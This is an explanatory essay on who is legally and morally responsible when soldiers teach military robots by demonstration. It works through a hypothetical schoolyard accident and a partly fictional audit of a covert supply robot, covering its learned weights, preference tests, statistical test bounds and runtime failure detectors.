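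Additional Protocol I uses a slightly different test, which is whether the commander had information that should have led them to recognise the crime. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read similar wording to mean that a commander must have had some warning. A chamber of the International Criminal Court read "should have known" as requiring commanders to make more active efforts to find out. A commander who inherits a robot with no list of its lessons might therefore be guilty under the "should have known" test but not under the Protocol's.

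Both tests require that a subordinate committed a crime. A robot cannot commit one because it has no intentions in the legal sense, and a soldier who taught it in good faith may not have committed one either. Military law on negligence is more relevant in most such cases. Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes dereliction of duty, including through neglect, if the person knew or reasonably should have known of the duty.

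A soldier who deliberately teaches a robot to attack civilians is as guilty as one who aims a rifle at them, but one who teaches a reasonable lesson that later causes harm has probably committed no crime. If the army requires teachers to report each lesson, a soldier who doesn't may be guilty of dereliction of duty. Without such a rule, the soldier may have no duty to neglect, so an army that hasn't decided who may teach will also struggle to hold anyone responsible for teaching badly.

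American courts give developers considerable protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over design defects. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about. In 1992, a federal appeals court dismissed claims against both the government and the makers of the Aegis air-defence system over the Iranian airliner that a US Navy ship shot down in 1988.

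The condition about warnings is the most useful one for a robot that soldiers can teach. A developer who knows that the robot can't distinguish a school from a warehouse should tell the army before delivery. If soldiers later teach the robot to drive past the school, the developer can argue that the dangerous behaviour did not exist when the robot left the factory. That argument is weaker if the developer sold the robot by promising that anyone could teach it.

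### A shortcut that outlives its reason

In March, the residents of a town near the front have fled. Enemy artillery is shelling the main road, so Sergeant Ruiz teaches a supply robot to cut through an empty schoolyard at 5 metres per second. Captain Hale, the company commander, approves. Both have acted sensibly, and the robot delivers ammunition and water for weeks without being hit.

By September, the front has moved and the school has reopened. Captain Osei's company has taken over the robots, whose menu includes a behaviour called "fast resupply". One morning, a soldier selects it. The robot enters the schoolyard, and a child steps out from behind a shed six metres ahead. If the robot needs half a second to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second, it needs this much room to stop:

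5 × 0.5 + 5² ÷ (2 × 2) = 8.75 metres

The robot hits the child. At 2 metres per second, it would have stopped in 2 metres. Its software has not changed since March, but the higher speed that protected it then makes it dangerous in September.

Ruiz taught a lawful lesson for a good reason and could be at fault only for breaking a rule, such as one requiring a note on why the robot should use the yard. Hale no longer commands the robot, so Hale's command responsibility doesn't cover what happened in September. But Hale may have been negligent if the handover didn't mention a shortcut that depended on the town being empty.

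Osei had control but did not know about the shortcut. If the robot had crossed the schoolyard every day for two weeks, Osei should have known, because any commander paying attention would have found out. If this was its first trip and the only clue was the name "fast resupply", it would be much harder to blame Osei personally. Driving supplies is not an attack, and nobody meant to hurt the child, so the likely charge against anyone is dereliction rather than a war crime. If Osei learned about the accident and still allowed the robot to use the yard the next day, the case would be far more serious.

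A robotics technician in Osei's brigade would have been well placed to notice the problem. Technicians might, for example, review every inherited behaviour when a unit takes over a robot. But the Army describes the role as advisory, so it is not clear that a technician could have blocked this behaviour. The first candidates had to commit to only three years after training, so a robot may still be in use after the technician who approved its lessons has left.

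### Is anyone responsible?

Some philosophers argue that cases like this leave a "responsibility gap". Andreas Matthias made this argument about learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow made a similar one about autonomous weapons in 2007. On this view, it is fair to blame people only for what they could foresee and control. Ruiz could not foresee that the school would reopen while the robot still used the yard, Osei did not know about the lesson, and the developer did not choose the route. Punishing the robot would be pointless. A child has been hurt through a series of human decisions, yet perhaps nobody deserves much blame. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use weapons if nobody can fairly answer for what they do.

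Marcus Schulzke replied in 2013 that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among people who each control part of what happens. New commanders routinely inherit hazards they did not create, such as worn brakes or a badly placed ammunition store, and have a duty to find out about them. On this view, Osei's mistake was to use a behaviour without asking what it did. Osei did not need to foresee the accident in detail to be responsible for it, just as a commander who sends out an uninspected truck need not predict where it will crash.

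The reply is convincing when a commander could have found out about the lesson with reasonable effort. But nobody can discover a schoolyard shortcut by inspecting a robot the way a mechanic inspects brakes, and Osei could not have read about it if nobody had written it down. Blaming the captain anyway would make Osei a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. More of the blame should go to the senior officers who allowed soldiers to teach robots without keeping records. Criminal law rarely covers such decisions, so there can be a responsibility gap in court even when it is clear who should have acted differently.

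A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already requires forces that lay mines to record where they put them, so that others can find and clear them later. If a similar duty had applied to taught behaviours, Osei would have had a record of where the shortcut was and the reason for it, and it would have been much easier to decide who was at fault.

The child's family may still get little. Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do, but the state owes compensation only if it has violated the law, and an accident may not be a violation. American forces can make voluntary payments to injured civilians without admitting fault.

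## Auditing one taught behaviour from start to finish

If someone had examined the supply robot when Captain Osei's company took it over, they could have found the schoolyard shortcut before the robot hurt a child. No army appears to have published an audit of a field-taught robot, so this example is partly fictional. The robot, its features and its four covert drives come from the Army and Carnegie Mellon trials, but the people, the order, the weights and the test results are made up.

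Before 5 a.m., Captain Moreau has to get the robot from a tree line to a village well, where its camera can watch a crossroads at dawn. The robot must not be seen from a road along the ridge. The order also forbids vehicles to enter a clinic compound marked on the map or block the civilian road through the village. Park, a robotics technician who did not teach the robot, carries out the audit.

### The record of the lessons

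Park starts by finding out where the behaviour came from.

| Entry | Fictional record |
| --- | --- |
| Teacher | Corporal Lind, who drove all four demonstrations |
| Date and place | 3 May, eastern edge of the village, in daylight |
| Order at the time | Cross without being seen from the village road |
| Restrictions at the time | None on buildings or roads |
| Software | Planner 2.1, terrain recognition 7 |
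| Features | Obstacle, road and grass, two blurred copies of each, and a constant |
| Starting weights | Random, with the values saved |
| Teacher's reason | "Keep behind the houses" |
| Later corrections | None |

The software versions affect what the weights mean. Wigness and colleagues used one terrain-recognition program for the covert drives and a faster one for the danger-zone trials. They also changed how far the blurring extended and more than doubled the number of maps. Ten weights learned with the old maps would not work with the new ones.

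Park then replays the drives on a map and compares them with Moreau's order. Lind reached the destination each time, but was hiding from the village road, not the ridge. Two of the drives ran along the ridge side of the houses, in full view of anyone on the ridge. The obstacle maps have the same values on both sides of a wall, so the robot had no way to learn which side to use.

The training area had no clinic, so Park writes "no evidence" for the clinic restriction. A checklist that recorded only violations would count all four drives as successes. The drives also had no deadline, and Lind crossed the road once but never drove along a lane.

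### Reading the weights

Wigness and colleagues did not publish the covert weights, so suppose that the obstacle map blurred over five squares has a weight of +1.5 and the one blurred over ten squares has a weight of −0.5. On its own, the −0.5 looks like a dislike of buildings. But the two maps overlap, and the robot adds their effects together. Right beside a wall, where the maps might have values of 0.8 and 0.6, the total is:

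1.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

It is therefore safer to calculate the reward for a whole square than to interpret the weights one by one. If the constant is −1 and being on a road adds −0.5, the rewards are:

- beside a wall, off the road: −1 + 0.9 = −0.1
- open ground: −1
- a paved lane beside a wall: −1 + 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.6
- an open road: −1 − 0.5 = −1.5

Moreau can read this list and object to it. The robot prefers a paved lane between houses to open ground, but the captain would rather it crossed a dark field than used a lane where people live and drive.

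The list also predicts trouble at the clinic, where the robot will drive through the yard instead of going around it. The yard has a long wall and two open gates. The route through it has 60 squares beside the wall and scores −6. The route around the outside has 40 squares beside walls and 30 of open ground, and scores −34.

### What the robot cannot sense

Park goes through the order looking for words that have no counterpart in the robot's features.

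| Words in the order | What the robot would need | What it has | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic compound | The boundary | Walls like any others | Close the area in the route planner |
| Civilian road | Which road the order means | One feature for all roads | Mark the road on the map |
| Block | The width left for traffic, and for how long | Nothing | Agree on a definition and measure it |
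| Unseen from the ridge | Sight lines from the ridge | Nothing | Add a map of what is visible from there |
| Before 5 a.m. | A clock and an estimate of travel time | Nothing | Calculate the departure time |

Park and Moreau agree that the robot blocks the road if it leaves less than 3 metres of clear width for more than a minute. The lane is 4 metres wide and 100 metres long. The robot is 1 metre wide and drives half a metre from the wall, which leaves only 2.5 metres clear, so it has to be out of the lane within a minute. It takes 50 seconds at 2 metres per second, which complies, but 100 seconds at 1 metre per second, which doesn't. The covert weights don't affect speed, so someone has to set the speed separately.

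The remedies can also interfere with one another. The small robot's runtime monitor needs the same 6-metre margin here as around the mosque. If the civilian road runs along the compound wall and is 5 metres wide, the margin covers the whole road. A robot that stopped at the edge of the margin might stay out of the clinic but block the road. The route planner therefore has to account for the closed area before the robot sets off.

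### Questions that expose a wrong reward

More than one reward function fits Lind's drives, so to tell which one the robot learned, Park needs test sites where they lead to different routes. Software can retrain the robot from 100 random sets of starting weights, keep the versions that fit the drives about equally well, and search maps for places where those versions take different routes.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, study how short such a test can be. They compare it to a driving test that a person could give to any robot. The tester shows the robot pairs of routes and checks that it prefers the right one. Each right answer means that the robot's weights satisfy an inequality:

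θ · (features of better route − features of worse route) > 0

Here θ is the list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each weight by the matching difference and adding the results. Many of these inequalities follow from others, so the tester can leave out the redundant questions.

A version with two weights shows how this works. Let *w* be the weight for being beside a wall and *r* the weight for being on a road. Moreau's order of preference is a wall away from the road, then open ground, then a paved lane between houses, then an open road. For routes of equal length, two questions are enough to check this ranking:

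| Choice | Right answer | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wall or open ground, both off the road | Wall | *w* > 0 |
| Open ground or paved lane between houses | Open ground | *w* + *r* < 0 |

If both conditions hold, *r* must be negative, and the whole ranking follows. Asking the robot to choose between a wall and an open road, as in the earlier training-site example, adds nothing. It tests only whether *w* is greater than *r*, which already follows from the other two answers.

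The wall-seeking reward from that example (*w* = 1, *r* = 0) fails the question about the lane. The road-avoiding reward (*w* = 0, *r* = −1) passes it but scores the wall and open ground equally. The audited robot has *w* = 0.9 and *r* = −0.5, which add up to 0.4, so it also fails the lane question. The audit would need further questions to establish how long a detour the robot should accept to stay on better ground.

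Brown and colleagues found similarly short tests in simulation. Two route comparisons were enough to test a robot that had to reach a goal on a small grid without entering water. In simulated driving, they collected 100 preferences from a simulated person, and one test using only six was perfectly accurate. A pilot study with preferences from real people produced a test that was 72 per cent accurate, which is too low to approve an armed robot.

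The method assumes that the robot consistently maximises a reward, and that its reward and the tester's are weighted sums of the same features. The features are not shared in the clinic case, because Moreau cares about the compound and the robot has no feature for it. The robot could therefore answer both questions correctly and still drive through the yard.

### Turning drives into a readable rule

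Moreau may find a written rule easier to check than a set of weights. Software like that of Fahim and colleagues can learn such a rule from good and bad runs, but bad runs are hard to get from soldiers because they would have to demonstrate dangerous behaviour, such as driving into a clinic.

*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) describes a method that needs only good examples, because it uses the teacher's effort as evidence. If the teacher took a longer route than necessary, a rule probably required it. The software proposes a short formula that fits the demonstrations, then searches for a route that also obeys the formula but takes less effort. If it finds one that takes much less, the formula must be missing something, so the software treats the easier route as a bad example and tries again.

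In one simulated task, a robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal. After one demonstration, the software did not learn that the coffee machine had to come before the goal, because that order was also the most efficient. It learned this rule from a second demonstration, on a floor plan where the robot had to double back.

In another, a quadrotor had to inspect three regions around a building without hitting it. With one demonstration, the software mixed up the building and one of the regions, so its formula required the quadrotor to visit the building. With two or more, the software found the right formula. The computation took 44 minutes.

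For the covert drives, such software might produce "pass beside the houses before you reach the destination". Moreau would immediately see that this rule doesn't mention a clinic. The method is also less likely to treat a coincidence as a rule. If Lind happened to stay ten metres from a mosque, and driving closer would have made the route no shorter, the distance isn't evidence of a rule. But a long detour around a patrol would look like a rule. Someone also has to tell the software in advance how many places or conditions the rule involves.

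Several formulas may still fit. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) use software to find a sequence of events that one candidate formula allows and another forbids, then ask a person whether the sequence is acceptable. In tests on 36 target rules, the software found a formula equivalent to the target every time when it compared its best candidate with every rival. Beyond its starting examples, it needed an average of 6.2 answers for unrestricted sequences and 2.5 in simulated settings such as an office or a taxi route.

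A busy captain could answer that many questions. But a program stood in for the person and never gave a wrong answer. The program could also give hints, such as that something required was missing. When the hints were wrong and the software used them to narrow its search, it succeeded in only 54 to 74 per cent of runs.

A rule inferred from the drives describes Lind's driving, but the robot may have learned something else, so Park should infer another rule from the robot's runs and compare the two. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) presents a method for finding short formulas that distinguish desirable from undesirable strategies learned through reinforcement learning. A unit could use a similar method to describe in words how a corrected robot differs from the version the unit approved.

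### Running the tests

Park first checks the planned routes on a computer, then tests the robot in a training area, with tape marking a mock clinic.

| Test | Fictional result |
| --- | --- |
| Wall or open ground | Takes the wall, as intended |
| Open field or paved lane | Takes the lane |
| Clinic with both gates open | Drives through the yard |
| Four-metre lane at 1 metre per second | Blocks the road for 100 seconds |
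| Lookouts on the ridge | See the robot in 7 of 10 runs |

The lookouts provide the evidence that the original covert trial lacked. They don't know when or where the robot will start, and on some nights Park doesn't send it, to measure how often they report a robot that isn't there. Park also has a skilled driver steer the robot across the village by remote control. If the lookouts see it just as often then, the village may not offer enough cover for anyone.

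Suppose Park corrects these faults and the robot then passes the mock clinic four times without entering it. If it has a probability *p* of entering on each run and the runs are independent, the probability of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
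| --- | --- |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

Four runs without a violation therefore do not rule out a robot that enters the clinic half the time. If Park decides beforehand to tolerate one violation, it takes 473 runs to get the bound under 1 per cent.

### Why field trials count for less

Roy and Huang prove a similar bound for learned rules. Their proof requires that the rule be fixed before testing begins and that the tests be independent samples from the conditions of interest. Field trials with a teachable robot usually meet neither requirement.

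At most of their sites, Wigness and colleagues ran four trials between the same two points, two in each direction. Before each trial, a person drove the robot to fill in the map. The weather, the buildings and the robot's calibration probably changed little between trials. A planner that always picks the highest-scoring route will also tend to choose the same route given the same map.

Suppose a robot always enters the compound at 20 per cent of sites and never at the others. Park picks one site at random and runs the robot there 299 times. There is an 80 per cent chance that all 299 runs will be clean, and the formula would then wrongly put the violation rate below 1 per cent. One run at each of 299 randomly chosen sites would be much better evidence, though few armies have that many practice villages.

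Even independent tests can miss a rare problem. Roy and Huang tested 135 wrong formulas on random runs in simulated settings. They caught 3 within 60 tests and 21 within 300. The others gave the right answer on nearly all random runs. If the clinic leaves both gates open on one night in 500, there is a 55 per cent chance that 299 random nights will not include one. Park has to test the open gates deliberately, and should report those runs separately because they don't show how often the problem would arise in normal use.

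Correcting the robot can also invalidate its earlier clean runs, because thirty seconds of retraining can change all ten weights. Repeating all 299 runs at ten minutes each would take about 50 hours, so a robot that gets three lessons a week would need about 150 hours of testing a week.

Park can save much of that time by storing the maps from earlier tests and having the corrected robot plan a route on each one. Where the route stays the same and nothing else has changed, the earlier run is still useful evidence, so Park needs to drive only the routes that have changed. The comparison would have caught the lesson about the patrol on the forest track, because the robot's planned route would have moved into the scrub.

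### The decision and what reopens it

Park advises Moreau not to use the behaviour for this mission. The clinic result alone is enough reason, and the ridge result means the robot would probably fail at its main purpose. The unit can close the compound in the planner, add a map of what is visible from the ridge, and have Lind record new drives that use the map. If there isn't time to test the new version, a soldier can drive the robot by remote control.

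Moreau's approval of a version should cover only that version, on that vehicle, in that area and under that order. Repeating the whole audit after every change would be too slow, so Park lists which parts to repeat.

| Change | What to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| A correction, or a lesson copied from another robot | Read the weights, replan on the stored maps, and drive any routes that changed |
| A new order or restriction | Compare it with the drives, list what the robot cannot sense, and run targeted tests |
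| New cameras or terrain software | Everything except the record of who taught the robot |
| A larger vehicle | Tests of visibility, road width and braking |
| A new village or season | The search for sites where plausible rewards disagree, then new test drives |
| A new commander | Review the audit with that commander before first use |
| Repeated takeovers in one place | Stop using the behaviour there until someone finds the cause |

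### When nobody can read the weights

Many newer robots use a large neural network that turns camera images directly into actions. It may have millions of weights, none of which stands for walls or roads. With such a network, Park could still keep records, compare the drives with the order and run tests, but could not calculate what a square of road is worth.

The short test of route preferences also loses its guarantee if the tester can only watch what the robot does. Brown and colleagues prove that, with only that evidence, no finite number of observed actions can establish that a robot is exactly aligned. For example, a robot that chose at random between a correct and a wrong turn would make ten correct turns in a row about once in 1,024 attempts. Some neural policies include randomness, so repeating a test at one site can reveal more about them than about a planner that always takes the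 best-scoring route.

Tests before a mission cannot cover everything, so another option is to watch for failures while the robot works. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which was developed mainly at the Toyota Research Institute for robot arms that learn by imitation. It learns from successful runs what the robot normally observes and does, then scores how unusual each new moment is. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that changes during the task. A method called conformal prediction sets the threshold from other successful runs, so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate as long as conditions remain similar.

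The researchers tried several ways of calculating the score on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures the detector catches and the share of successes it lets pass. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The best score for each setting averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robots.

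Suppose a detector catches 74 per cent of failures and correctly passes 74 per cent of successes, and the robot fails on 5 runs in 100. Over 100 runs, the detector will raise about 4 correct alarms and 25 false ones. Soldiers who have to stop the robot for every alarm may soon start to ignore them.

False alarms became more frequent when conditions changed. In the real tasks, Xu and colleagues introduced a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it, and a towel in a new colour. With thresholds set under the original conditions, most of the scoring methods did worse, and some flagged nearly every run as a failure. Setting new thresholds helped, but it required successful runs in the new conditions, which a unit entering an unfamiliar village would not have.

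The detector also detects failures to complete the task, not rule violations. If the network had learned to drive along walls, a smooth trip through the clinic yard to the well could look like an ordinary success. The robot would still need a keep-out area with a separate runtime monitor, which works the same way regardless of how many weights the robot has.

*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) describes a way to give a robot written instructions after it has learned from demonstrations. The robot learns individual behaviours from labelled examples, and a temporal-logic instruction combines them only when the robot is in use. The instruction can refer only to conditions on a fixed list, so a commander could not use it to rule out the clinic unless "clinic" was already on the list.

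This flexibility also requires more testing. A robot with ten behaviours can combine them into 10,000 (10⁴) different four-step missions. Park could not test them all, and passing a separate test of each behaviour would not show that the robot can safely switch from one to another. If Moreau's order called for crossing the village, waiting beside the well and returning another way, Park would have to test that whole sequence.
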